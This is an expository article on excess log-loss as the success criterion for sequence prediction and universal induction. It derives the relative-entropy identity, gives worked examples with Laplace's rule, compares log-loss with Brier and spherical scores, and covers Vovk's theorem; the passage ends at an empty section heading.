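# Sublinear cumulative log-loss as the success criterion for sequence prediction and universal induction

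## The prediction problem and excess log-loss

Sequence prediction is the problem of forecasting a growing sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, a forecaster sees the symbols so far, assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, then learns which one occurs. The symbols can be coin tosses, letters in a text, DNA bases or daily rises and falls in a share price. The problem goes back at least to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow if it has risen every day for five thousand years. Its most ambitious modern form is universal induction, the search for a single predictor that does well on every sequence with some computable regularity behind it. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a predictor in 1964. Some of its advocates present it as a solution to the philosophical problem of induction, but *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) disputes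 this.

Much of the theory judges predictors by the same standard. After each symbol, the predictor incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that symbol. Its excess loss is the sum of these penalties minus the sum it would have incurred by using the true probabilities. The predictor succeeds if the expected value of this excess grows more slowly than the number of symbols.

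### Sources, predictors and the chain rule

Sequences are made of symbols from a finite alphabet, such as heads and tails. $x_{1:n}$ denotes the first $n$ symbols of a sequence, and $x_{<t}$ denotes the symbols before position $t$. The source, $\mu$, is the true probability distribution from which the infinite sequence is drawn. It is fully described by the probability $\mu(x_{1:n})$, for every finite string $x_{1:n}$, that the sequence begins with that string. The empty string must have probability 1, and the probability of any string must equal the sum of the probabilities of its one-symbol extensions. There are no other restrictions. Later symbols may depend on earlier ones in any way, and the source may be deterministic, putting probability 1 on a single sequence.

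The probability of the next symbol, given the past, is a ratio:

$$\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\mu(x_{1:t})}{\mu(x_{<t})}.$$

Multiply these ratios together for $t = 1, \dots, n$ and everything cancels except the probability of the whole string. This is the chain rule:

$$\mu(x_{1:n}) = \mu(x_1)\,\mu(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots\mu(x_n \mid x_{<n}).$$

Laplace's answer to the sunrise question makes a good example. Laplace's rule says that after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

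$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

Laplace's rule counts one imaginary head and one imaginary tail before the first real toss, so no outcome gets probability zero. (With a larger alphabet, the denominator is $n$ plus the number of letters.) Boris Ryabko (2008) works through the string 01010 in *Applications of Universal Source Coding to Statistical Analysis of Time Series*. Laplace's rule gives its five symbols the probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 2/5 and 3/6, and their product is 1/60. The probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 3/7, so the longer string 010101 has probability 1/140. The two string probabilities are enough to recover this forecast, since 1/140 divided by 1/60 is 3/7.

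So a rule for forecasting the next symbol and a probability distribution over whole sequences carry the same information, except after a string of probability zero, where the conditional probabilities are undefined. Daniil Ryabko (2020), in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, concludes that predictors and sources are the same kind of object. The predictor $\rho$ is therefore also a distribution over sequences, and it differs from the source $\mu$ only in that $\mu$ generates the symbols and $\rho$ supplies the forecasts $\rho(x_t \mid x_{<t})$.

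### Log-loss, and why the raw total won't do

The log-loss of a forecast is $-\ln \rho(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, where $x_t$ is the symbol that occurred. A forecast of 1 for the right symbol costs nothing, a forecast of 1/2 costs 0.69, a forecast of 1/100 costs 4.6, and a forecast of 0 costs infinity. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The logarithm has several things going for it as a score. One of them, as Merhav and Feder (1998), in *Universal Prediction*, point out, is plain convenience, because it turns the products in the chain rule into sums:

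$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\ln \rho(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;=\; -\ln \prod_{t=1}^{n} \rho(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;=\; -\ln \rho(x_{1:n}).$$

The total log-loss on a string is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole string, however the losses were spread over the individual steps. Laplace's rule, which learns from earlier symbols, gives 01010 probability 1/60 and loses $\ln 60$, about 4.1 nats. A predictor that ignores the past and always assigns probability 1/2 to each symbol gives the same string probability 1/32 and loses less, about 3.5 nats.

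A predictor's total log-loss depends on both how unpredictable the source is and how poor the forecasts are, so the total alone doesn't show whether the predictor is good. Suppose a predictor has lost 693 nats over 1,000 coin tosses. If the coin was fair, the forecasts were perfect, because the true probability of each outcome is 1/2 and predicting it gives a loss of $\ln 2$ per toss, whatever the outcome. But a predictor would have the same total loss if the coin had two heads and it kept giving heads a probability of 1/2 through a thousand heads in a row.

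The expected loss of the true probabilities is the source's entropy. This is 0.693 nats per toss for a fair coin, 0.637 for a coin that lands heads two times in three, and zero for a two-headed coin. No forecaster can achieve a lower expected loss, so even one who knows that a coin is fair would fail a criterion that required raw loss to grow sublinearly. A criterion can instead require the loss above the entropy to stay small. Merhav and Feder split expected loss into these two parts for prediction in general. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) uses the same split when applying the theory to language models, which are also trained to minimise log-loss.

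### The excess, derived line by line

Take one step first. As Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, spells out for Solomonoff's predictor, subtracting the loss of the true probabilities from the predictor's loss leaves the logarithm of a ratio:

$$-\ln \rho(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \bigl[-\ln \mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr] = \ln \frac{\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\rho(x_t \mid x_{<t})}.$$

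On a single toss this number can be negative. Say that a coin lands heads with probability 2/3 and the forecaster says 1/2. If the toss comes up tails, the forecaster had given tails more probability than the truth did, and comes out ahead by $\ln(3/2)$, about 0.41 nats. Luck like this is the reason for taking an expectation. The excess log-loss over $n$ symbols is

$$D_n = \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln \frac{\mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\rho(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right],$$

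where $\mathbf{E}$ averages over sequences that come from the source $\mu$.

There are two ways to go on from here, and both are useful. One keeps the steps apart. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the expectation at step $t$ can be taken in two stages: average over the next symbol with the past held fixed, then average over pasts. That gives

$$D_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{E}\left[\,\sum_{a} \mu(a \mid x_{<t}) \ln \frac{\mu(a \mid x_{<t})}{\rho(a \mid x_{<t})}\right],$$

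where $a$ runs over the alphabet. The inner sum is the relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, between the true distribution of the next symbol and the predicted one. In general, the relative entropy of a distribution $p$ to a distribution $q$ over the same outcomes is $\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$. An outcome that cannot happen ($p(a)=0$) contributes nothing, and one that can happen but that $q$ rules out makes the whole sum infinite. The outer expectation has to be there because forecasts depend on the past, and the past is itself random.

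The other way merges the steps. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the sum inside the definition of $D_n$ is the logarithm of a single fraction. Its numerator is the product of the source's $n$ conditional probabilities, and its denominator is the product of the predictor's. By the chain rule these two products are just the probabilities of the whole string:

$$D_n = \mathbf{E}\left[\ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\rho(x_{1:n})}\right] = \sum_{x_{1:n}} \mu(x_{1:n}) \ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\rho(x_{1:n})}.$$

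This is again a relative entropy, now between the two distributions over strings of length $n$. Many arguments in the subject rely on the identity between the stepwise sum and the whole-string formula. We want to know how good the individual forecasts are, which the stepwise sum measures, and the identity lets us find that sum from the probability that a predictor gives to a whole string, which we can usually calculate.

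$D_n$ is never negative. That follows from the Gibbs inequality, which says that no relative entropy is negative, and *Infinite Shannon entropy* (2012) contains a proof that needs only the fact that the curve $x \ln x$ bends upwards. From this it follows that for positive numbers

$$x\ln\frac{x}{a} + y\ln\frac{y}{b} \;\ge\; (x+y)\ln\frac{x+y}{a+b},$$

with equality only when $x/a = y/b$. Now let $x$ and $y$ be the true probabilities of two outcomes, and $a$ and $b$ the predicted ones. Read this way, the inequality says that if we stop distinguishing between the two outcomes and lump them together, relative entropy can only fall or stay the same. Keep lumping until a single outcome is left. Its probability is 1 under both distributions, so the relative entropy has come down to $1\cdot\ln 1 = 0$, and it can't have started lower than that. It started at exactly zero only if the two distributions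 were the same all along.

The argument still holds if the predictor's probabilities add up to less than 1. Solomonoff's do because, as Chedid explains, some of the programs behind them stop producing output. The lumping then ends at a positive number instead of zero.

It follows that no predictor has lower expected log-loss than the true probabilities, though one may do better on a particular run. Each step adds zero or more to $D_n$, so $D_n$ never decreases as $n$ grows. Good forecasts late in the sequence stop the excess from rising, but they don't remove what earlier forecasts added.

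A forecaster can't compute $D_n$ because it depends on the unknown true distribution $\mu$. They can add up their own log-loss, but not the log-loss of $\mu$. $D_n$ is useful for proving results about predictors, while people who want a score they can compute from the data compare predictors with each other.

### The criterion

A predictor $\rho$ succeeds on a source $\mu$ if

$$\frac{D_n}{n} \to 0 \quad\text{as } n \to \infty.$$

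The cumulative excess log-loss may grow without limit as long as the average excess per symbol goes to zero. Daniil Ryabko (2018), in *Characterizing predictable classes of processes*, calls this prediction "in expected average KL divergence" and describes it as a rather weak requirement. It applies only to forecasts of the next symbol, and only on average over time and in expectation.

The criterion relates one predictor to one source. Usually the aim is a predictor that meets it on every source in some class, but definitions of such universality differ. In *Universal RoShamBo Machine via Universal Probability*, lecture notes for an MIT course, Ryu (2025) calls a predictor universal only if the largest $D_n$ over the class grows sublinearly, which means that a single rate of convergence covers every source. Merhav and Feder use the term weak universality when the rate may depend on the source.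 They note that this is the most one can achieve for very large classes, such as all Markov sources of unknown order.

### Linear, logarithmic and bounded growth

Go back to the coin that lands heads with probability 2/3 and the forecaster who always says 1/2. The expected excess on each toss is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\frac{2/3}{1/2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1/3}{1/2} \approx 0.192 - 0.135 = 0.057 \text{ nats},$$

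or about 0.082 bits. That is not much, and over ten tosses hardly anyone would notice. But the forecaster never changes their mind, so the thousandth toss costs as much as the first. After 1,000 tosses the excess is about 57 nats, and the average stays at 0.057 for ever. This is linear growth, and the predictor fails.

Now take Laplace's rule on a coin that always lands heads. The source has no uncertainty and loses nothing, so all of the predictor's loss is excess. The forecasts for heads run 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. In the product each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves a probability of $1/(n+1)$ for $n$ heads in a row. So

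$$D_n = \ln(n+1)$$

exactly, which is about 6.9 nats after 1,000 tosses. The excess never stops growing. But the first toss costs 0.69 nats and the thousandth only 0.001, and the average goes to zero. Growth here is unbounded but sublinear, and the predictor succeeds.

The always-heads coin is in fact the worst coin for Laplace's rule. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, show that the rule gives a string with $k$ heads in $n$ tosses the probability $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$. If the coin lands heads with probability $p$, independently each time, the ratio of true to predicted probability is then

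$$(n+1)\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Everything after the factor $n+1$ is the probability of getting exactly $k$ heads, which is at most 1. So the excess is at most $\ln(n+1)$ for every coin and every run of tosses.

Taking the expected logarithm of the same expression gives the sharper result that $D_n$ equals $\ln(n+1)$ minus the entropy of the number of heads. For the 2/3 coin and 1,000 tosses, this is about 6.9 − 4.1 = 2.8 nats, compared with 57 for the stubborn forecaster. For the first dozen tosses or so, the stubborn forecaster has a slightly lower total expected loss, because Laplace's rule adjusts too strongly to a few early results.

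The excess can also stay below a fixed bound forever. Suppose a forecaster thinks the coin is either fair or two-headed and gives each possibility a weight of one half. The forecaster then predicts with a Bayesian mixture, which is a weighted average of the candidate distributions. The mixture gives $n$ heads in a row a probability of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot 2^{-n}$, which is always more than one half, so on the two-headed coin the excess never reaches $\ln 2$. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* proves more generally that if the source is among the candidates and has weight $w$, the excess never exceeds $\ln(1/w)$.

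The three rates of growth look like this in nats:

| Tosses | Always 1/2, on the 2/3 coin (linear) | Laplace's rule, always-heads coin (unbounded, sublinear) | Half-and-half mixture, always-heads coin (bounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 2.4 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 57 | 6.9 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 56,600 | 13.8 | 0.69 |

The predictor that fails the criterion has the smallest excess in the table at ten tosses. The criterion applies only to the long run and sets no number of tosses at which the long run begins.

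Excess log-loss can grow without bound and still be sublinear. The information theorist Rafail Krichevsky's variant of Laplace's rule counts half an imaginary head and half an imaginary tail instead of one of each. Its excess on the always-heads coin after 1,000 tosses is about 4.0 nats, compared with 6.9 for Laplace's rule, and in general it grows like $\tfrac12\ln n$. Boris Ryabko reports Krichevsky's proof that no predictor can improve on this rate for all coins at once, so some unbounded growth is unavoidable when the coin's bias is unknown and could be anything.

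The excess grows with the number of quantities the predictor must learn. If each symbol depends on the previous $k$ binary symbols, Ryu's notes give an excess of about $2^k\cdot\tfrac12\ln n$, since the predictor has to keep a separate count for each of the $2^k$ possible contexts. With $k=10$, that is roughly 7,000 nats after a million symbols, or only 0.007 nats per symbol. For a predictor built from the Lempel–Ziv compression method, the bound on average excess for such sources also goes to zero, but only like $\log\log n/\log n$, a rate Ryu calls extremely slow.

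When a predictor fails this criterion, its excess typically grows linearly, but it can do worse. If the predictor gives probability zero to something that can happen, its excess is infinite from that step on. The average $D_n/n$ can also oscillate without converging, in which case Daniil Ryabko, in his 2020 monograph, judges the predictor by the limit superior of $D_n/n$.

No predictor has sublinear excess log-loss on every source. The monograph proves this in two lines by constructing, for any predictor, a sequence in which each symbol is the one to which the predictor gives the lowest probability. With two symbols that probability is at most 1/2, so the predictor loses at least $\ln 2$ on every step. The source that produces this sequence with certainty loses nothing, so $D_n$ is at least $n\ln 2$. The sequence can be as simple as alternating heads and tails, which is the one constructed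 for Laplace's rule. The rule's forecasts depend only on the number of heads and tails so far, not their order, so they stay around 1/2. After 1,000 tosses its excess is about 696 nats, compared with 693 for a forecaster that always assigns probability 1/2.

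## Why the score is logarithmic

Excess loss could also be defined with other penalties. For example, a forecaster could be scored by the squared error of each forecast, and succeed if its expected total exceeded that of the true probabilities by a sublinear amount. The theory uses the logarithm for several reasons, which rest on different premises, and some are much stronger than others.

### Proper scoring rules

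A penalty should at least not reward forecasters for misstating what they believe, but some natural penalties do. One example is 1 minus the probability given to the outcome that occurs. For the coin that lands heads two times in three, a forecaster who states the true probability of 2/3 has an expected penalty of 4/9, but could reduce it to 1/3 by declaring heads certain.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasting the true probabilities minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other forecast does. *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) traces the idea to a 1950 paper by Glenn Brier and a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. Three strictly proper rules are standard. In the table, outcome $i$ has true probability $p_i$ and stated probability $q_i$, outcome $j$ occurs, $y_i$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lVert q\rVert$ is the square root of $\sum_i q_i^2$.

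| Score | Penalty | Expected excess over the true probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | $-\ln q_j$ | $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$ |
| Brier | $\sum_i (q_i-y_i)^2$ | $\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2$ |
| Spherical | $1-q_j/\lVert q\rVert$ | $\lVert p\rVert-\sum_i p_i q_i/\lVert q\rVert$ |

The last column shows why all three are strictly proper. The logarithmic entry is the relative entropy, which is positive unless the forecast is exact, by the Gibbs inequality. The Brier entry is a sum of squares. In the spherical entry, the subtracted term is the length of the projection of $p$ onto $q$, which is less than the length of $p$ unless the two point in the same direction. With two outcomes, many authors count the squared error only once, as $(y-q)^2$, which halves the Brier values.

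Infinitely many other scores are also proper. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes them using a 1989 theorem by Schervish. Suppose a missed fault causes a loss of 1 and a review causes a loss of $c$, so a review is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds $c$. A bad forecast can lead to a needless review, with an avoidable loss of $c$, or a missed fault, with an avoidable loss of $1-c$. Every sufficiently regular proper score for two outcomes is a weighted sum of this avoidable loss over all thresholds $c$ between 0 and 1, and any non-negative weights give a proper score. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score gives them weight $1/(c(1-c))$, which grows without limit as $c$ approaches 0 or 1. Requiring a score to be proper therefore doesn't determine which decisions should count most.

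### The same total under any grouping

One argument for the logarithm is that, by the chain rule, total log-loss depends only on the probability the predictor assigns to the whole string. The total is therefore the same whether the predictor forecasts a text letter by letter, in pairs of letters or all at once.

Under the Brier score, which of two forecasters does better can depend on whether their forecasts are scored separately or jointly. McCutcheon's *In favor of logarithmic scoring* (2019) gives an example with two cities. The first forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo, and the second gives 1/3 and 4/5. Both treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both. When the squared errors are added city by city, the second forecaster has the lower, and so better, score, 0.484 against 0.5. When the Brier score is applied to the four possible combinations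 of weather, the first has the lower score, 0.75 against 0.844. Under both methods, the total log-loss is 1.39 nats for the first forecaster and 1.32 for the second.

McCutcheon points out that a knockout tournament with 64 competitors can unfold in $2^{63}$ ways. Forecasts for the 63 matches played are enough to compute the log-loss on the whole tournament, but computing its Brier score requires a probability for every way it could have gone. Sequence prediction has the same structure, and the bound of $\ln(n+1)$ for Laplace's rule was derived from the probability of a whole string.

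This argument for the logarithmic score assumes that the way symbols are grouped into forecasts shouldn't affect the total. Someone who has to act on each symbol as it arrives can reject that assumption, forecast one symbol at a time, and add up squared errors without ambiguity. They lose a convenient way of proving theorems, but they haven't made a mistake about what good forecasting is.

Grouping also bears on an objection about symmetry. Reinhard Selten argued in 1998 that stating $q$ when the truth is $p$ should add as much expected loss as stating $p$ when the truth is $q$. The Brier score satisfies this and log-loss doesn't. Stating 1/2 when the truth is 1/4 adds 0.131 nats of expected log-loss, and the reverse error adds 0.144. McCutcheon replies with two forecasters who make these opposite errors about two independent events. Each has an excess Brier loss of 1/8. If each also forecasts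 the other's event correctly and is scored on the four joint outcomes, the excess Brier losses become 1/16 and 5/64, although neither forecaster has made a new error. Their excess log-losses stay at 0.131 and 0.144, because a correct forecast of an independent event adds no excess log-loss.

A predictor also has to update, and it does so by conditioning, which means taking ratios of its old probabilities. *Updating by minimizing expected inaccuracy* (2020), a post on the philosophy of belief, examines whether this rule follows from choosing new probabilities that minimise expected inaccuracy. The rule follows with a logarithmic measure of inaccuracy but not with the Brier measure, though the post also argues that the elementary score behind the logarithmic measure isn't strictly proper.

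### Locality

A score is local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. With three or more outcomes, the logarithm is the only proper local score, apart from a constant multiple. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) credits the rule to Good's 1952 paper. McCutcheon credits the uniqueness proof to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, while *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (2011) cites Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979). Bernardo's aim was to show that designing an experiment to maximise expected information is a special case of maximising expected utility.

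The proof is short. Let the penalty be $f(q_j)$, where $f$ is smooth and $f(1)=0$. With three outcomes, the expected penalty is

$$p_1 f(q_1) + p_2 f(q_2) + p_3 f(1-q_1-q_2).$$

Propriety requires a minimum at $q_1=p_1$, $q_2=p_2$. The derivatives must vanish there, which gives

$$p_1 f'(p_1) = p_2 f'(p_2) = p_3 f'(p_3).$$

This holds for all possible values of the three probabilities, so $x f'(x)$ must be constant, which gives $f(x) = -C\ln x$. McCutcheon shows that we don't need to assume $f$ is smooth, because smoothness follows if $f$ is strictly decreasing.

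McCutcheon motivates locality with a coin toss that is followed by a die roll only if the coin lands tails. Amy assigns probability 0.7 to heads, 0.1 to tails followed by a six, and 0.2 to tails followed by any other number. Beatrice assigns 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15, so they agree about the coin but disagree about the die. If the coin lands heads, the die is never rolled, yet Amy's Brier penalty is 0.14 and Beatrice's is 0.135. The difference comes entirely from their untested opinions about the die. Log-loss gives them equal penalties because both assigned 0.7 to heads.

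Non-local scores can also rank a forecaster who gave the actual outcome more probability below one who gave it less. Suppose the first of three outcomes occurs. The forecast (0.52, 0.48, 0) gave it more probability than (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), but has the worse Brier penalty, 0.46 against 0.375. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that only the logarithmic score avoids such reversals and is consistent with Bayesian reweighting of rival experts. The choice of score can make little practical difference. Bickel rescored five years of a Stanford exam in which 1,030 students had assigned probabilities to four answers per question. Logarithmic and quadratic totals ranked the students almost identically, with a correlation of 0.991, though the correlation on single questions fell as low as 0.906. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring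 Rules*, also favours locality and recommends always including the logarithmic score when evaluating forecasts.

The uniqueness theorem fails for two outcomes because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, which makes every score trivially local. To apply the theorem to a binary sequence, we have to group symbols into blocks of two or more and require the block scores to be local, which relies again on the premise that grouping shouldn't matter.

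Critics also object that log-loss doesn't measure how far a forecast is from the truth. If the true probability is 0.9, forecasts of 0.85 and 0.95 are equally far off and have the same expected Brier excess, but their expected excess log-losses are 0.011 and 0.021 nats. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* proves that when two forecasts are equally far from the true probability, the one nearer to 1/2 always has the better expected logarithmic score. Whether this is a defect depends on whether errors should be compared as differences or as ratios. The forecast of 0.95 halves the probability of the rarer outcome, while 0.85 raises it by only half.

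### Code lengths and capital

Log-loss also has a physical meaning as the length of a message. Suppose we encode strings in bits so that no codeword is the start of another, which lets a reader tell where each one ends. If the codeword for string $x$ has $\ell(x)$ bits, the sum of $2^{-\ell(x)}$ over all strings can't exceed 1, so these numbers behave like probabilities. Conversely, any predictor yields a code whose lengths are $-\log_2\rho(x_{1:n})$, rounded up. For example, Laplace's rule gives 01010 a probability of 1/60, so its log-loss is about 5.9 bits and its codeword has 6 bits.

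The rounding adds less than one bit for the whole string. Rounding up after each symbol could add almost a bit per symbol, so the total would grow linearly. Merhav and Feder note that arithmetic coding avoids this and still encodes the symbols one by one. So $D_n$, converted to bits, is the expected number of bits wasted by using the predictor's code instead of the source's, and the predictor succeeds if the waste per symbol tends to zero.

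McCutcheon argues that the number of bits matters even to a forecaster who sends no messages, because it measures how much the forecaster learns when the outcome arrives, and the less there is left to learn, the more the forecaster already knew. The argument is appealing, but it assumes Shannon's measure of information, so it won't persuade someone who measures knowledge by squared error.

Total log-loss also has a betting interpretation. *The Aggregating Algorithm and Predictive Complexity* (Kalnishkan, 2002) describes a game in which a player divides £1 between the two possible next symbols, keeps only the part on the symbol that occurs, and divides that again. If the player divides the money in proportion to the predictor's probabilities, the capital after $n$ rounds is $\rho(x_{1:n})$, and its negative logarithm is the total log-loss. Paying odds on the winning stakes would multiply every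 such player's capital by the same factor, so the odds cancel when we compare a player who follows $\rho$ with one who knows $\mu$. The expected logarithm of the ratio of the second player's capital to the first's is $D_n$, so the average excess $D_n/n$ is the growth rate the first player loses through imperfect forecasts.

At even odds, where winning stakes double, a player who always predicts a probability of 1/2 keeps £1 for ever. On the coin that lands heads two times in three, a player who knows the bias typically has about £4 × 10²⁴ after 1,000 tosses. A player who uses Laplace's rule typically has about a sixteenth of that, but has the same growth rate in the long run.

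The argument assumes that players reinvest everything and care about growth. A player who wanted the highest expected capital would bet it all on heads every time, and would soon be ruined. One can defend proportional betting without assuming that people value money logarithmically. If the tosses are independent, the law of large numbers implies that a player who maximizes the expected logarithm of capital will almost surely end up ahead of any rival who uses another fixed division. But this defence requires repeated reinvestment, which many uses of forecasts don't involve.

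### Vovk's theorem

Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, instead compares scores by which forecasters are optimal under each one on a given infinite binary sequence. The sequence need not come from any source. Let $q$ be the forecast probability that the next symbol is 1. A score $\lambda$ assigns a loss of $\lambda_1(q)$ if the symbol is 1 and $\lambda_0(q)$ if it is 0, and a perfect forecast has zero loss.

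A score is mixable if there is a number $\eta>0$ for which the points $(u,v)$ satisfying

$$u \le e^{-\eta\lambda_0(q)}, \qquad v \le e^{-\eta\lambda_1(q)} \qquad \text{for some forecast } q$$

form a convex set. Convexity allows us to merge forecasters. If we average their exponentiated penalties for each possible outcome, some single forecast does at least as well as the average on both. Kalnishkan shows that a merged forecaster built this way from $N$ others never loses more than $(\ln N)/\eta$ beyond the best of them, on any sequence. For log-loss with $\eta=1$, the exponentiated penalties are the probabilities themselves and merging is ordinary averaging. The Brier and spherical scores are mixable too, but absolute error is not.

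Predictive complexity, written $K^\lambda$, is the loss of an ideal strategy with unlimited computing time. It is defined using superloss processes, which are functions on strings with the following property: at every string, there is a forecast such that appending a 0 or a 1 raises the function by at least the forecast's penalty for that bit. Any forecaster's running loss is a superloss process. The definition uses only the superloss processes that a program can approximate by ever better upper bounds. No computable forecaster is best on all sequences, but if the score is mixable, this wider class has a smallest member, up to an additive constant, and that member is $K^\lambda$. For log-loss, it is the negative logarithm of the universal mixture, again up to a constant.

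Randomness deficiency is a forecaster's total loss minus $K^\lambda$. If it stays bounded as the sequence grows, the forecaster is optimal for that sequence, because no computable method can beat the forecaster by more than a constant. The forecaster has then missed no regularity that a program could exploit indefinitely, and Vovk calls the sequence random with respect to that forecaster.

The theorem states that a computable forecaster who is optimal for a sequence under log-loss is optimal for it under every computable, proper, mixable score. The proof gives a stronger inequality. Write $L^{\ln}$ and $L^\lambda$ for the forecaster's total losses under the two scores, and $K^{\ln}$ for predictive complexity under log-loss. Then

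$$\eta\,(L^\lambda - K^\lambda) \;\le\; (L^{\ln} - K^{\ln}) + c,$$

where the constant $c$ depends on the score but not on the forecaster or the sequence.

To see why, suppose that the forecaster says $q$, and let $a$ and $b$ be the increases in $K^\lambda$ if a 0 or a 1 comes next. The points $(e^{-\eta a}, e^{-\eta b})$ and $(e^{-\eta\lambda_0(q)}, e^{-\eta\lambda_1(q)})$ both lie in the convex set, and the latter is on its edge. A straight line touches the set there and has the whole set on one side, and propriety determines the slope of the line. In symbols,

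$$(1-q)\,e^{-\eta(a-\lambda_0(q))} + q\,e^{-\eta(b-\lambda_1(q))} \le 1.$$

The combination $G = L^{\ln} + \eta(K^\lambda - L^\lambda)$ rises by $-\ln(1-q)+\eta(a-\lambda_0(q))$ if a 0 comes next and by $-\ln q+\eta(b-\lambda_1(q))$ if a 1 comes next. Negating and exponentiating these increases gives the two terms of the inequality, which add up to at most 1. The increases are therefore at least the log-losses of some forecast, so $G$ is a superloss process for log-loss. A program can approximate $G$ from above. Since $K^{\ln}$ is the smallest such process up to a constant, $K^{\ln} \le G + c$, and rearranging gives the result.

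The converse fails for the Brier and spherical scores. Take a sequence of ones and a predictor that gives the wrong symbol probability $1/t$ at step $t$. We start at $t=2$, because at $t=1$ the log-loss would be infinite. Up to step $n$ the totals are

$$\sum_{t=2}^{n} -\ln\Bigl(1-\frac1t\Bigr) = \sum_{t=2}^{n}\ln\frac{t}{t-1} = \ln n, \qquad \sum_{t=2}^{n}\frac{1}{t^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}-1 \approx 0.645.$$

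An ideal strategy loses only a constant on a sequence of ones, so this predictor is optimal under squared loss but not under log-loss. Its forecasts are those of Laplace's rule on the always-heads coin, with the steps renumbered. The results differ because a small error $e$ in a nearly certain forecast adds about $e$ to the log-loss but only $e^2$ to the squared loss. *The fundamental nature of the log loss function* gives a general test: a smooth score can replace log-loss in the theorem exactly when $(1-q)\lambda_0'(q)$ stays above some positive number. This expression equals 1 for log-loss and $2q(1-q)$ for squared loss, which is zero at $q=0$ and $q=1$. *The Geometry of Mixability* (2023) extends the idea to comparisons between any two mixable scores.

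Vovk concludes that log-loss, as the most selective of the standard scores, is likely to lead to better prediction algorithms. The theorem doesn't establish this, because being more selective doesn't in itself make a score better. If a forecaster cares about squared error, the extra regularities that log-loss would expose may not be worth pursuing. The theorem is a stronger argument for log-loss when nobody knows what the forecasts will be used for.

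### Log-loss and squared loss at the sublinear threshold

Vovk's theorem distinguishes bounded from unbounded deficiency. The sublinear criterion is coarser, and a predictor whose excess grows like $\ln n$ satisfies it. More extreme versions of the counterexample satisfy it too. If the wrong symbol gets probability $t^{-0.6}$, the total squared loss stays below 5, while the total log-loss passes 600 nats within a million steps but grows only like $n^{0.4}$. For squared loss, Vovk's construction can bring the growth close to $\sqrt n$, which is still sublinear.

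Let $p$ be the true probability of a 1 at some step and $q$ the forecast. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, prove that for two outcomes, relative entropy bounds the expected excess loss from forecasting $q$ instead of $p$ under every smooth, convex, strictly proper score, up to a constant factor. For squared loss, the bound follows from comparing derivatives. As $q$ moves away from $p$, the expected excess changes at the rate $(q-p)\,w(q)$, where $w(q)$ is 2 for squared loss and $1/(q(1-q))$ for log-loss. The log-loss weight is never less than 4, so relative entropy is always at least twice the squared error. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses the same weights to compare penalties for small mistakes. At a probability of 0.01, the weight is about 101 for log-loss and 2 for squared loss.

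For the other direction, use $\ln x \le x-1$ in the formula for relative entropy. This gives an upper bound of $(p-q)^2/(q(1-q))$. If the forecasts always stay between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, we can sum both bounds over the steps and take expectations to get

$$2S_n \;\le\; D_n \;\le\; \frac{S_n}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)},$$

where $S_n$ is the expected total of $(p-q)^2$, which is also the excess squared loss. So $D_n$ and $S_n$ are sublinear together. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the factor on the right is 101.

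A fixed floor can also make a predictor fail. On a source that always produces ones, a predictor that can't go above $1-\varepsilon$ loses at least $-\ln(1-\varepsilon)$ at every step, so neither excess is sublinear. Laplace's rule succeeds on this source because it has no such floor. The two scores still agree on a deterministic source if the predictor always gives at least 1/2 to the symbol that comes next. Its log-loss at each step is then at most 1.39 times the probability it gave the wrong symbol, and the average of those probabilities can't exceed the square root of the average of their squares.

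Without a floor on its probabilities, a predictor can succeed under squared loss and fail under log-loss. Suppose every symbol in a sequence is 1, and the predictor forecasts 1 with certainty except at steps $t = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on, where it gives 1 a probability of $e^{-t}$. After 1,024 steps, it has made eleven bad forecasts, with a total squared loss below 11 and a total log-loss of 2,047 nats. The average squared loss tends to zero, but the average log-loss never falls below 1 nat per symbol. These errors would barely affect someone who risks a fixed sum on each forecast, but they would ruin a bettor who reinvests everything.

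### The infinite penalty

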